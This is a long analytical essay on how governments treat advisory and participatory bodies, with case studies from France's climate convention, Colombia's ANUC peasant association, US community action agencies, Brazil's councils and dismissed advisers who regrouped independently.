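France's Citizens' Convention for Climate was well publicised but had no legal right to a government reply. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over a fuel tax. The organisers chose 150 people by lot and asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met from October 2019 to June 2020. Experts advised them, and lawyers helped turn their ideas into legal text.

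Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation. This was an unusually strong promise, but it covered only what would happen to the proposals next, since a president cannot guarantee how parliament will vote.

The members made 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 of them within days and rejected the other three, which were a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and officials then weakened many of those he had accepted. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the government's bill set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many more routes. In December 2020 Macron said that a text was not the Bible or the Quran just because 150 citizens had written it.

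The number of proposals the government adopted depends on how one counts those it adopted only in part, such as the one on flights. Ministers included them and put the number at around 100. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only the proposals that had survived unchanged, and put them at about 10%. Both counts can be accurate. Reporterre's is the fairer test of a promise not to filter, but the ministers' count is more useful for judging whether the convention had any influence, which it clearly did.

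The members met again in February 2021 to judge the response. On average they gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France close to the 2030 target. They were not neutral judges, and some disappointment was inevitable after such a promise. But they gave citizens' conventions in general a much higher mark as a way to improve democracy, so they do not seem to have turned against the idea itself.

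Macron should have made a smaller, more precise promise. He could have committed the government to answering each proposal by a fixed date, and agreed with the members beforehand on what would count as adopting one. The convention also needed a small staff to stay on after it ended and check the government's claims. The Climate Change Committee can raise an ignored recommendation again every year, but the French members had gone back to their ordinary lives by the time ministers were rewriting their proposals.

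### The case for private advice

Advisers may be franker in private. Someone who thinks a policy is failing can tell the minister while it is still easy to change course, and can suggest a half-formed idea without having to defend it in public. Some subjects also need secrecy, such as an unrepaired weakness in the electricity grid or a company's unpublished trial data. American committees must normally give the public at least 15 days' notice of a meeting, and in an emergency there may not be time.

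Some of the best evidence on candour comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, although it makes decisions as well as giving advice. In 1993 the committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data, but they also engaged less with their colleagues and conformed more. The economists judged that the benefits probably outweighed the harms. Their results support the worry that publication makes some members less candid, even with a five-year delay, but they don't support keeping everything secret.

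Secrecy can also damage the advice it is supposed to protect. Early in the covid pandemic, the British government withheld the names of most members of SAGE, its emergency science group, partly for their security. In April 2020 the press revealed that the prime minister's chief political adviser had attended its meetings. Without minutes, outsiders could not tell whether he had just listened or influenced the scientists. The government published most of the names in early May and began releasing the minutes later that month. SAGE went on advising ministers for the rest of the pandemic, so publication evidently did not stop its work.

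### Delayed publication with a fixed limit

Most of these concerns are about the discussion, while the public mainly needs the conclusions and the reasons for them, so a charter can keep the discussion confidential for longer. The periods below are one reasonable choice for a body that advises on ordinary policy.

| Material | When it becomes public |
|---|---|
| Final advice, with the evidence and calculations | 30 days after the minister receives it |
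| Minutes and dissents, without attributing remarks to individuals | Six weeks after the meeting |
| Full record of who said what | Five years after the meeting |
| Government's reply | Four months after the advice becomes public |

The exact length of these periods matters less than when they begin. Many governments would prefer to publish advice only after they have made a decision, but this lets a minister hide a report by never deciding. If the period starts when the advice arrives, the minister gets a month to think in private and cannot extend it by waiting.

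A security exception should cover particular passages, not whole reports. Someone outside the department, such as a senior legislator with security clearance, should approve each cut, and the published version should mark where text was removed. In an emergency the body can advise by telephone, as long as it writes the advice down afterwards and the same 30 days apply.

The rules for the reply need as much care as its deadline. The government should have to say whether it accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation, give its reasons, and name a department and a date for anything it accepts. The charter can also state that a non-committal answer counts as a rejection. Ministers could still reject any recommendation, but they could no longer answer without deciding, as the British government did with nearly a third of the committee's recommendations on cutting emissions.

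## When the body is meant to represent the public

Rules on publication work only if somebody outside government reads the advice and objects when ministers ignore it. An expert panel relies on journalists or campaigners to do this. A popular organisation has members who can march, strike or vote together, and a government that wants to close it has to consider how they will react.

This protects the organisation, but it also gives the government a stronger reason to break it, because a million organised farmers can occupy the land of a minister's supporters, while a panel of toxicologists can only embarrass him. The government can also sponsor a rival organisation that claims to speak for the same people, which it seldom needs to do against experts.

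In the 1960s the national governments of Colombia and the United States took this risk. Each wanted to bypass local politicians who stood in the way of helping poor people, and each paid to organise the poor as allies. These allies soon made demands of their own, as elected Indigenous bodies did of the Australian governments that set them up.

### A president recruits the peasants

Colombia passed a land reform law in 1961, but by 1970 the state had bought or expropriated less than 1% of the country's farmland. The Liberal and Conservative parties were sharing power under the National Front pact, and landowners had influence in both. Carlos Lleras Restrepo, a reforming Liberal, became president in 1966. According to Zamosc's *Transformaciones agrarias y luchas campesinas en Colombia*, Lleras knew he could not carry out the reform through official channels alone. He needed outside pressure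 on the landowners, so he bypassed the parties' patronage networks and linked the peasants directly to the state.

Lleras also hoped that if peasants prospered, they would buy more from Colombian industry, stay out of the crowded cities and keep supporting the National Front. Bagley, in *The State and the Peasantry in Contemporary Colombia*, thinks Lleras probably wanted a rural base for a future presidential campaign too. And Lleras meant to keep control. The state had already sponsored thousands of neighbourhood boards to build schools and roads, and some had formed militant regional federations. While Lleras was organising the peasants, his government was undercutting those federations with official councils.

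Decree 755 of 1967 created a register of people who used state farm services and promoted associations among them. Lleras used a decree because landowners could have resisted a bill in Congress. The state farm bank's representative on the planning committee, who spoke for large landowners, had already called the idea politically dangerous.

The result was the National Association of Peasant Users (ANUC, in its Spanish initials). The agriculture ministry trained 75 promoters to set up local associations. The associations elected municipal boards, the boards sent delegates to regional assemblies, and a five-member national executive sat at the top. By June 1971 ANUC had 968,490 members in 496 municipal associations, by Bagley's count. *Protagonismo e incidencia comunitaria de la ANUC en Quinchía, Risaralda (1967-1980)* (Berón Ospina and Jaramillo Marín, 2024) gives 989,306. Both totals are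 based on a register of service users, so many members may have done little more than fill in a form. ANUC cost the ministry less than a dollar per member.

Southern Affairs' *The Agrarian Question and the Peasant Movement in Colombia* (1986), a review of Zamosc's book on ANUC, reports his view that the government designed the association to be limited and dependent on the state. But in Quinchía, in western Colombia, Berón Ospina and Jaramillo Marín found that the association drew on village cooperatives and old Liberal loyalties, so its members had some habits of organising that did not come from the ministry. Those habits may help explain how the association, which officials had taken three years to build, could turn against them within a year.

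Lleras opened ANUC's first national congress in July 1970. He warned the delegates that politicians would try to use them, and announced that the association would be independent of the state and the parties. He left office a month later. ANUC was now formally independent, but the ministry still paid for its promoters and newspaper.

### The occupations of 1971

In 1968 Lleras had passed a law that let tenants and sharecroppers claim the land they worked. Many landowners responded by evicting them, and tens of thousands lost their plots. The law was meant to help ANUC's members, but it left many of them desperate just as they acquired a national organisation.

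The new president, Misael Pastrana, was a Conservative with little interest in redistribution. His government replaced Liberal promoters with Conservatives, which further alienated ANUC's leaders. These leaders belonged to neither party's establishment, and left-wing activists were gaining influence over them. The leaders told peasants to carry out the land reform themselves.

In February 1971, 16,000 peasant families occupied land in 316 places across 13 departments, according to Comisión de la Verdad's *El campesinado y la guerra* (2022), part of the final report of Colombia's official truth commission. Suárez's *El movimiento campesino colombiano* gives the same number of families for the whole year, so the February figure may be too high. One witness told the commission that in Antioquia, neighbours from several towns would enter an estate at night and plant plantains or put up huts before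 morning.

Zamosc counted 645 land occupations in 1971. Tenants and sharecroppers on traditional estates carried out 41% of them, and settlers on public or unused land carried out 36%. In most occupations, therefore, people were claiming land that they already worked or that nobody was farming.

Pastrana's government called the February occupations a coordinated attempt to disturb public order. They were coordinated and illegal. In July the government suspended land redistribution indefinitely. In August ANUC's leaders published a "Peasant Mandate" that authorised peasant committees to expropriate large estates without compensation. Few governments would keep funding an organisation with that programme. Pastrana had a reasonable case for withdrawing ANUC's subsidy, but he went much further.

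### Building a loyal wing

The interior minister blocked the mandate's distribution. In October 1971 the agriculture ministry stopped funding ANUC's newspaper and broke a promise to provide offices and equipment in Bogotá. The agriculture minister, Hernán Jaramillo Ocampo, then set up a second ANUC under his ministry's supervision. ANUC groups had occupied his own estate that year, so he had a personal stake in the conflict.

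The loyal organisation became known as the Armenia line, and the independent one as the Sincelejo line, after the town where it held its congress in July 1972. According to Zamosc, the government offered incentives to leaders loyal to the Liberals or Conservatives to break away. The ministry's new promoters also put pressure on the local associations. They had public money to distribute and could grant or revoke an association's legal recognition, so a local leader who stayed with Sincelejo could lose both.

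The government used some disagreements that it had not created. Sur's *Las luchas campesinas del 21 de febrero de 1971, circunstancias y consecuencias*, a retrospective by someone who worked with ANUC in the 1970s, describes a quarrel over elections. In 1972 the president of the Huila association stood for his departmental assembly. Leaders on the Atlantic coast, where many activists rejected elections on principle, attacked him for it, others defended him, and the government encouraged the split.

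ANUC's members also wanted different things. Landless families on the coast wanted estates broken up, while smallholders in the mountains mostly wanted credit, better prices and roads. The ministry could give the smallholders much of what they wanted without redistributing any land, and the Armenia line found its strongest support among them. Zamosc faults the radical leaders for paying the smallholders too little attention.

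The Sincelejo line tried to replace the ministry's money by charging members one peso a month. The journalist Germán Vargas estimated that it kept about 300,000 followers after the split. If all of them had paid, the dues would have raised 3.6 million pesos a year, well over half of the five to six million the ministry had been spending annually on the whole campaign. But collection was slow, and the organisation was often short of funds. It also took money from European churches and aid groups, but some delegates objected to depending on foreigners, and by 1974 its congress was fighting over the issue.

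Vargas estimated that the Armenia line had only 10,000 followers and that about 500,000 people had left the organisation. The minister said Sincelejo had five or six thousand militants, while Sincelejo claimed at least 750,000 members. Bagley finds Vargas's figures the most reasonable. If they are roughly right, the government's wing never won over many peasants, but the split drove out half the membership, which suited the government nearly as well.

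### Force, and what else weakened ANUC

In January 1972, government officials, party leaders and landowners' associations met at Chicoral and agreed to stop redistributing land and favour large commercial farms instead. The government declared the radical ANUC illegal, evicted occupiers and repeatedly jailed its leaders. In December 1975, under the next president, Alfonso López Michelsen, soldiers closed its headquarters and confiscated its files.

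Suárez attributes the deaths of more than a hundred peasant leaders between 1971 and 1978 to the authorities' repression and the landowners' armed gangs. The Comisión de la Verdad also describes detentions and torture by state agents, mostly of people in the Sincelejo line. In April 1979 police in Majagual burned down 19 houses belonging to ANUC families, who had shown proof that the state's land reform institute had given them the plots. Guerrilla groups also endangered the association. They tried to control land that peasants had won on their own, and officials treated the peasants as guerrillas.

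Zamosc's yearly count of occupations helps to separate the possible causes of the decline.

| Year | Land occupations | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 47 | Lleras declares ANUC autonomous, then leaves office |
| 1971 | 645 | Pastrana suspends redistribution and the ministry cuts off funds |
| 1972 | 54 | Chicoral agreement, and open support for the Armenia line |
| 1973 | 51 | New laws put the agreement into effect |
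| 1974 | 123 | López takes office and continues the policy |
| 1975 | 70 | The army closes Sincelejo's headquarters |
| 1976–78 | 41 in total | Rural aid programmes continue alongside repression |

Bagley writes that militants carried out more than a thousand occupations in 1972 and 1973, about ten times Zamosc's number. Zamosc's series seems safer to use because it breaks the cases down by year and region and the truth commission relies on it.

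Several writers point out that rural life improved in the mid-1970s. Coffee and sugar prices rose, marijuana brought in money, and perhaps a million or more Colombians found work in Venezuela. López also offered credit and technical help to peasants who already had some land. This probably made people less willing to risk a land occupation after 1974, but it cannot explain why occupations fell by more than 90% in 1972. The change in government policy fits the timing much better, although such a large wave might have subsided somewhat anyway.

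The independent Sincelejo wing had few allies by then. The Liberal and Conservative union federations marched against it in Bogotá on the day its 1974 congress opened. The Communist Party had at first backed the Armenia line, hoping to gain a foothold and to weaken rival left-wing groups in Sincelejo. Those groups then fought one another for control of the association. Its leaders tried to escape the infighting by forming their own party, which won about 15,000 votes in 1978. In February 1981, most of the remaining Sincelejo wing rejoined the Armenia line in a single association under close government control.

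So the state ended up with roughly the organisation it had first designed, though a much smaller one. The truth commission credits the occupations with making the land reform institute buy estates faster, and some families obtained titles to land they had occupied. But according to Suárez, the institute redistributed land to only about 3% of the families it had considered eligible in 1970.

This fits Piven and Cloward's claim about disruption better than their doubts about permanent organisations. Peasants had been occupying land for decades, but they did so on this scale only after they had a national association.

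ANUC still exists. Sur described it in 2025 as the most widespread peasant organisation in Colombia, though very uneven from region to region. It was cooperating with President Gustavo Petro, who had put land reform back on the agenda and, like the president who issued Decree 755 nearly six decades earlier, wanted peasant support against landowners.

### Community action in the United States

The US government paid for local agencies but never went as far as Lleras, who created a national membership. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the main law in President Lyndon Johnson's "war on poverty", funded community action agencies to plan and run local services. It required them to operate with the "maximum feasible participation" of the residents and groups they served. A new federal body, the Office of Economic Opportunity, gave money directly to these agencies, many of which were private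 non-profit organisations outside city hall's control. Within a few years there were about a thousand agencies.

Congress had not defined the phrase. Some drafters mainly wanted to stop white officials in the South from excluding black residents. Others thought poor people should do some of the work, and a few expected them to run the agencies.

The mayors objected within months. In Syracuse, New York, a federal grant paid a university centre to train organisers, who registered voters and helped public housing tenants protest against the city. The mayor complained that Washington was financing his opponents. In June 1965 the mayors of San Francisco and Los Angeles drafted a resolution accusing the Office of Economic Opportunity of "fostering class struggle". The national conference of mayors preferred to take its complaints privately to Vice President Hubert Humphrey.

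The mayors were partly protecting their own interests, but they could also fairly ask why these boards should speak for the cities' poor. Voters had elected the mayors, while very few people had helped elect the representatives of the poor. When Philadelphia held a vote for its neighbourhood representatives in 1965, under 3% of those eligible took part, and in Los Angeles under 1% did.

Johnson needed the mayors, most of whom were fellow Democrats. In September 1965 his budget director, Charles Schultze, advised him that the government should not be organising the poor politically, and Johnson agreed. The Office of Economic Opportunity stopped funding the Syracuse centre directly and sent it to the city's own agency for money. In 1966 Congress reserved much of the community action budget for national programmes such as Head Start, which provides preschool education, leaving less for organising.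 It also required that year that representatives of the poor hold at least a third of each agency's board seats.

#### A rival organisation in Mississippi

The case of the Child Development Group of Mississippi closely resembles the creation of the Armenia line. The group ran Head Start centres with community action money and employed many poor black parents and civil rights activists, giving them an income that local white employers could not take away. Senator John Stennis, who had great influence over federal spending, accused it of misusing funds. Some of its bookkeeping was poor. In 1966 the Office of Economic Opportunity announced that it would stop funding the group and gave a large grant to a new organisation with a more moderate board.

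The group had allies that ANUC lacked. Churches, trade unionists and northern liberals campaigned for it and published a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to Sargent Shriver, the director of the Office of Economic Opportunity. The government restored part of its funding within months. But the rival also kept its grant, and the original group lost its central role in the state's programme over the next two years.

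### The Green amendment

In 1967 the whole poverty programme needed renewal, and its supporters were short of votes in the House of Representatives. Edith Green, a Democrat from Oregon, proposed an amendment that won over many southern Democrats. It let a state or local government become the community action agency for its area or choose another organisation to fill that role. It also gave public officials a third of the seats on each agency's board, democratically chosen representatives of the poor at least a third, and business, labour, religious and other private groups the rest.

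In histories of the programme, the usual figure is that fewer than 5% of local governments used the power to take over their agency, and nearly all the others confirmed the existing one.

On the simplest reading, the amendment was harmless. Most agencies ran nurseries, job training and legal advice, and had never threatened anyone. A mayor who took one over would have had to handle its staff disputes and take the blame for its failures. On this view, a few famous conflicts had led Congress to overestimate the problem.

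But a threat can work without being carried out. An agency director who knew that the city council could replace the agency had good reason to drop a rent strike before the council met. If directors behaved this way, takeovers would be rare because the amendment had succeeded, so the low number is compatible with both readings.

Better evidence would come from comparing what agencies did before and after 1967, especially in cities with hostile mayors. If the threat mattered, agencies in those cities should have cut back on protest and voter registration more than agencies elsewhere. Much of the disciplining seems to have come earlier, since the Office of Economic Opportunity had retreated in Syracuse in 1965 and Congress had restricted the money in 1966.

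The rule on board seats probably mattered more than the power to take over agencies, because it applied to every agency, whatever the local government decided. An agency with officials in a third of its board seats would find it hard to plan a campaign against city hall. Those officials could also defend the agency's budget. Someone assessing a similar reform should look at the provisions that take effect automatically before counting how often a government uses its optional powers.

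#### After the parent office closed

President Richard Nixon moved Head Start and other programmes to ordinary departments. In 1973 he appointed Howard Phillips to dismantle the Office of Economic Opportunity. A federal judge ruled that the administration could not shut down a programme that Congress had authorised and funded, and another ruling found that Phillips was serving unlawfully because the Senate had not confirmed him. In 1975 Congress replaced the office with a weaker Community Services Administration, which it abolished in 1981 at President Ronald Reagan's urging. The money now goes as a block grant to the states, which must pass most of it on to local agencies.

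By the 1970s the local agencies had become useful to the politicians they had once alarmed, and many local officials were defending them in Washington. About a thousand of the agencies survive. Their boards are still divided into three parts, and they now mainly deliver services.

### Moynihan and his critics

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped draft the poverty programme as a Labor Department official, attacked community action in *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969). He argued that reformers had turned an untested theory into national policy. Sociologists had suggested that delinquency came from blocked opportunities and that organising poor neighbourhoods would help open them. Officials adopted the idea without agreeing on what participation meant. They then paid people to confront local governments whose cooperation the programme needed, and seemed surprised when those governments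 fought back. In Moynihan's view, poor people ended up with raised hopes and very little money.

His account of the confusion is persuasive, and nobody has found a clear definition that he overlooked. His critics mostly dispute how typical the conflicts were. The psychologist Kenneth Clark and Jeannette Hopkins studied community action programmes in several cities for *A Relevant War Against Poverty* (1968) and found that poor people seldom had much real influence. If they were right, the usual failing was closer to Arnstein's tokenism than to class struggle.

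The political scientists Paul Peterson and David Greenstone argued in 1977 that Moynihan had judged the programme by the wrong standard. It did little to reduce poverty directly, but it brought black Americans into city politics at a time when many local governments excluded them. Board members and staff learned how budgets worked, and some later won public office. This is a strong reply, though it is hard to tell how many would have risen in politics anyway through the civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Their argument also partly confirms the mayors' suspicion that Washington was training the mayors' competitors.

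### Why the two ended differently

| | ANUC | US community action agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The agriculture ministry, then members and foreign donors | Mostly the federal government |
| Who chose the leaders | Members, through several levels of elections | Varied at first, then officials, residents and private groups |
| Allies | Few, with the main unions and the Communist Party opposed | Churches, unions, civil rights groups, members of Congress |
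| Main methods of control | A loyal rival, withdrawal of money, arrests and killings | Restricted grants, board rules and the threat of takeover |
| What remained | One association under government control by 1981 | Many local agencies, mainly delivering services |

Money doesn't explain the difference very well, because both ANUC and the American boards depended on the national government from the start. ANUC's leaders had come up through several rounds of elections, which gave them a better claim to speak for their members but also made them harder to control. Pastrana could not put officials on the national executive, so he built another ANUC, whereas the American boards were easier to change from within.

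Allies seem to have mattered more. The Mississippi group recovered part of its grant because powerful outsiders protested, and Nixon's opponents could go to court over money that Congress had approved. ANUC had lost its patron in 1970, and the organisations best placed to help it preferred the government's version. ANUC's aims were also different from those of most American agencies, which wanted better services. It wanted land owned by people who could call on the army or hire gunmen. More allies might have saved ANUC's offices, but they probably would not have persuaded landowners to give up their estates.

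Anyone founding a popular organisation should therefore ask who would defend it if its first patron left office. The organisation's legal recognition should not depend on the ministry that funds it, because a ministry with both powers can reward a breakaway group and disqualify the original. Members also need to elect leaders from each of the groups the organisation claims to represent. Otherwise a government can draw the neglected groups away with small concessions.

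### Brazil's participatory councils

In Brazil, a government moved against many participatory bodies at once. After the 1988 constitution, the country had built up a large system of national councils in which officials sat with representatives of unions, social movements and other groups. The councils dealt with subjects including health, the environment and children's rights, and some could make binding decisions. Civil society groups often elected their own representatives, so the councils were somewhere between an expert committee and a mass organisation like ANUC.

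In April 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro signed Decree 9,759, which abolished federal councils and committees without a firm basis in statute, unless the government chose to recreate them. His chief of staff said it would cut the number of councils from about 700 to fewer than 50. The government argued that they were costly, slow and full of allies of earlier left-wing governments. Officials had no complete list of the councils, and some were probably redundant. But because the decree abolished them as a group, with a deadline in June, the government did not have to show that any particular council was useless.

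The opposition Workers' Party challenged the decree, and Brazil's Supreme Court gave a provisional ruling that June. All the judges agreed that the president could not abolish a council by decree if a statute mentioned it, even if the statute did not describe its powers or members. Five of the eleven would have suspended the decree for the other councils as well, but the majority let the president close those.

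The government then changed councils it could not close. It cut the national environment council from 96 members to 23 and used a lottery to fill the few seats left for environmental groups. It dismissed the members of the children's rights council before their terms ended and replaced the election of civil society representatives with a selection process run by the ministry. The Supreme Court reversed the changes to the children's council, with a temporary order in December 2019 and a full ruling in 2021. A judge suspended the changes to the environment council only in December 2021, more than two and a half years after the government made them.

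President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revoked the decree on his first day in office in January 2023. By then, councils that had no basis in statute and that no ministry had recreated had not met for three and a half years.

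## What members can do under pressure

Bolsonaro's decree reached Brazil's Supreme Court because an opposition party took it there. Members of an advisory body can't count on such help, and most of their easier options are available only before the government announces a closure, when the only signs of trouble may be a cancelled meeting or a draft report that the department keeps sending back.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

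The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examined what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain from inside to try to improve it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving, which gives their complaints more time to work.

Resignations can weaken criticism from within or, in Hirschman's terms, exit can weaken voice. His example was public schools, where the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to private schools, and officials may be relieved to get fewer complaints. A minister may be similarly relieved when a panel's most critical member resigns.

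But voice also depends on the possibility of exit, since a minister can safely ignore a member who will obviously never leave. Suppose a resignation would do the minister an amount of harm R through bad publicity and lost expertise, the minister thinks it will happen with probability p, and giving way would do harm K. The minister has reason to give way if p × R is greater than K. A member can raise p by naming a specific condition and a date, and several members can raise R by agreeing to leave together. Threatening to resign can achieve more than resigning, because after a resignation the minister has already suffered the damage and gains little by conceding. A reputation for loyalty also helps, because people assume that a loyal member who threatens to go has a serious reason. These tactics help little on a panel that nobody has heard of, where R is close to zero.

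Hirschman also described how staying can go wrong. Several officials in President Johnson's administration opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former White House aide, Hirschman argued that the administration gave them a recognised role as in-house dissenters. They could feel that they had done their duty, while their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and discounted it. Such people often tell themselves that things would be worse without them, which is sometimes true but becomes easier to believe as things get worse.

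An adviser probably has little influence if ministers consult the body only after they have decided, or if they mention its existence more often than its advice. Members can check by trying to name one decision in the past year that they changed. If they can't, they would lose very little influence by leaving, and staying may help the minister present a finished decision as one that experts approved. Hirschman did see a respectable reason to stay in an organization longer than a customer would stay with a bad shop, which is that people who leave may still be affected by what it does. A vaccine adviser who resigns, for example, still has to live with the country's vaccine policy.

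### From the minutes to resignation

The easiest step is to put a concern in the minutes. American law requires federal advisory committees to keep detailed minutes, which the chair must certify as accurate. The entry should state which decision is at issue, what evidence is missing and when the member expects an answer, because officials can easily drop a vague expression of unease when they summarise the meeting. If the minutes omit the concern, the member can send the chair a written correction and keep a dated copy.

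A published dissent is more visible, and it can influence policy if it suits the government. In 1999 Britain's Royal Commission on Long Term Care recommended that the state pay for personal care, such as help with washing and dressing, for old people of any income. Two members, Joel Joffe and David Lipsey, dissented, arguing that this would be expensive and mostly benefit the better-off. The government rejected the proposal for England, although Scotland adopted it. The dissenters offered ministers the cheaper option, so the case is weak evidence that a dissent can persuade a government to do something it dislikes.

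An appeal to the legislature is riskier, because ministers usually regard it as disloyal. It is most likely to work if the opposition has the votes to act, as it did when Kevin Page wrote to Canada's opposition leaders in 2009. Susan Monarez, whom Trump dismissed as CDC director in August 2025, told a Senate committee that September that Kennedy had demanded that she approve the vaccine committee's recommendations in advance. Kennedy denied it. The hearing attracted a lot of attention, but he kept his job, and the CDC cut the childhood vaccine schedule in January. Members who want to speak to legislators are safer with a formal invitation, which gives the minister less of an excuse to retaliate.

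Suing is expensive, and the American advisers who sued over their own dismissals lost. Outside groups did better when they challenged how the government had put together the vaccine committee and the energy department's climate group. The two kinds of case raised different legal questions, but a member will often do more good as a witness in someone else's lawsuit than as a plaintiff. Lord Deben, for example, was a witness in the challenge to Britain's climate plan.

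An unpaid adviser may lose less by resigning than by suing, but can resign only once. A single resignation usually stays in the news for a day or two. In December 2017 all four remaining members of Britain's Social Mobility Commission resigned together. They included the chair, Alan Milburn, a former Labour minister, and Gillian Shephard, a former Conservative one, so ministers could not easily dismiss the protest as party politics. The government said it had already planned to look for a new chair. It appointed one the following year and filled the empty seats, but did not restore the commission's child poverty remit. The resignations after David Nutt's dismissal achieved more, probably because ministers legally had to consult the drugs council and its remaining members could still resign.

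### Refounding a closed body

When the Abbott government closed Australia's Climate Commission, all the former commissioners joined in founding a non-profit, the Climate Council. Within a week it had raised A$1 million in private money, more than the government had expected to save that year by closing the commission (Chuffart, 2013, *Australians react strongly to the abolition of the Climate Commission*).

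The commissioners kept their expertise and much of their audience, and the Council was still publishing more than a decade later. They had relatively little else to lose, because the Commission's job was to explain climate science to the public, which requires no confidential data or legal powers. The Climate Change Authority could not have become a private group so easily, because it would have lost its statutory right to review climate laws.

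Some commentators worried that the Council would depend on its donors. Tim Flannery, who had led the Commission, replied that the Council's constitution would forbid it to take money from anyone who tried to influence it. That rule covers a company that attaches conditions to a donation, but not ordinary supporters who are worried about the climate and might stop giving if the Council told them something reassuring. The donations also didn't protect other climate bodies. Chuffart hoped that the public's response would make the government reconsider abolishing the Authority, but the government went ahead with its bill.

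In early 2025 the US Commerce Department closed three committees that advised the Census Bureau, saying that their purposes "have been fulfilled". Members of one of them, the scientific committee, regrouped as the Independent Census Scientific Advisory Committee and held a public online meeting that September. Government Executive's *Census advisory committee meets despite Trump administration nixing it* (2025) reports that they approved 26 recommendations in three hours. The old committee's meetings lasted a day and a half, but the members had done most of the work before the September meeting.

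Continuing independently was fairly cheap for the Census Bureau's disbanded advisory committee. Schneider's *Experts independently resurrect Census Bureau advisory committee axed by Trump administration* reports that members had never received more than travel and lodging costs. A non-profit, the National Conference on Citizenship, provided administrative help. The panel also kept members whom the Bureau itself had vetted, so they are hard to portray as activists.

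The committee lost contact with the Census Bureau. The Bureau's leaders used to attend the committee's meetings, and its staff gave presentations. In *Recommendations and Comments to the Census Bureau* (Breidt 2022), the committee's chair at the time thanked them for detailed background material and for putting specific questions to the committee. No Bureau staff took part in the independent meeting, and the panel worked from published documents, according to the National Conference on Citizenship's *Census Advisory Committee Continues Work with Support from NCOC*. When journalists asked about the panel, the Bureau said the public could comment on its surveys through the Federal Register.

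Barbara Entwisle, who chaired the official committee and now chairs the independent one, argued that the Bureau had accepted recommendations because they were useful, rather than simply because they came from an official group. She is probably right, but the recommendations were useful partly because staff told the committee which problems they were stuck on. An outside panel has to guess what those problems are, and may spend months on a question the Bureau has already settled.

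The panel met again in March 2026 to discuss population estimates and data on race and ethnicity (CSDE, *Curran with the Independent Census Scientific Advisory Committee Host Public Meeting*, 2026). It made 20 more recommendations at a later autumn meeting, according to the National Conference on Citizenship. It is unclear whether the Bureau has acted on any of them. The Bureau used to publish written responses to the official committee, so outsiders could see how it had responded.

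### A rival vaccine schedule

The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents most of the country's pediatricians, had published a joint vaccine schedule with the CDC since 1995, but the two now publish separately. In January 2026, just after the CDC cut its list of diseases for routine vaccination to 11, the Academy recommended routine vaccination against 18. A dozen medical groups endorsed the Academy's schedule, and most practitioners preferred it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule despite CDC’s changes* (2026).

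State governments gave the Academy a much larger role than outside advisers normally get. Kates and Bell (2026), in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, found that by 20 January, 28 states, including the District of Columbia, had rejected federal advice on at least some childhood vaccines, and most of them had adopted the Academy's instead. Twenty-five had rejected the federal advice for all childhood vaccines, up from nine the previous September. By 10 March the total had reached 29 states and the District, according to News From The States. States also decide which vaccines children need to attend school, so they can give the Academy's advice some of the legal force it lacks nationally.

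Every state with a Democratic governor rejected the federal advice, but only a few with Republican governors did. Kates and Bell warn that conflicting recommendations could reduce vaccination rates that were already falling.

The Academy could not take over the official committee's legal role in insurance coverage. One paediatrician told CBS News that insurers should still pay for the vaccines the CDC had downgraded, because parents could choose them after talking to a doctor (*American Academy of Pediatrics releases childhood vaccine recommendations that differ from CDC*). But the Academy can't make insurers cover a new vaccine that the official committee has never considered.

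#### The liability warning

When the Academy first published a separate schedule, in August 2025, Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and pointed to donations of more than $50,000 from each of several vaccine makers, according to Fierce Healthcare. The donations are fair to raise, because disclosure of funding is one of the few checks on a private society, which does not have to follow the federal rules on balance and open meetings.

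Kennedy also warned that the 1986 law on vaccine injuries would not protect recommendations that depart from the CDC's. That law generally requires anyone seeking more than $1,000 from a vaccine's manufacturer or the person who gave it to apply first to a federal compensation programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026), the protection depends on whether the vaccine is listed in the official Vaccine Injury Table. The table covers 16 types of vaccine, including a meningitis vaccine that the CDC recommends only after an individual discussion with a doctor. The health department had not changed the table by May 2026, and the law does not explicitly allow the secretary to remove a vaccine from it.

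So the warning looks weak for vaccines already on the list, although Kennedy could try to remove some, and the courts would have to decide whether he can. It may still have worried doctors who would not read the statute. The warning also helped the Academy in court. The government argued that the CDC's schedule was only advice and that judges could not review it, but Judge Murphy cited Kennedy's warning as evidence that the schedule had legal consequences.

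CIDRAP's *Contrary to CDC changes, AAP advises vaccinating kids against 18 diseases* reports that Children's Health Defense, a group Kennedy founded, sued the Academy separately, accusing it of racketeering. An established society can afford lawyers, but a dozen former committee members without an organisation to support them might have to stop their work if sued. The Academy was still publishing its schedule in August 2026. It already had doctors who trusted it and its own committee on infectious diseases, so its success is weak evidence of what a newly dismissed panel could do alone.

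### Independent SAGE

David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, founded Independent SAGE in May 2020, while the official SAGE was still advising ministers on covid. The new group held its first meeting live on YouTube, then gave weekly briefings where scientists took questions from journalists and the public. Two of its members, the psychologists Susan Michie and Stephen Reicher, joined without giving up their seats on an official advisory subgroup.

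The group had well-known experts and could publish whenever it liked. As a group, it lacked the unpublished data that went to the official advisers, and ministers had no duty to consult it. Critics complained that its name could lead people to confuse it with the official group, and that it mixed scientific advice with campaigning. The second complaint is partly justified, since the group pressed for the virus to be eliminated, which involves a judgement about how much disruption people should accept.

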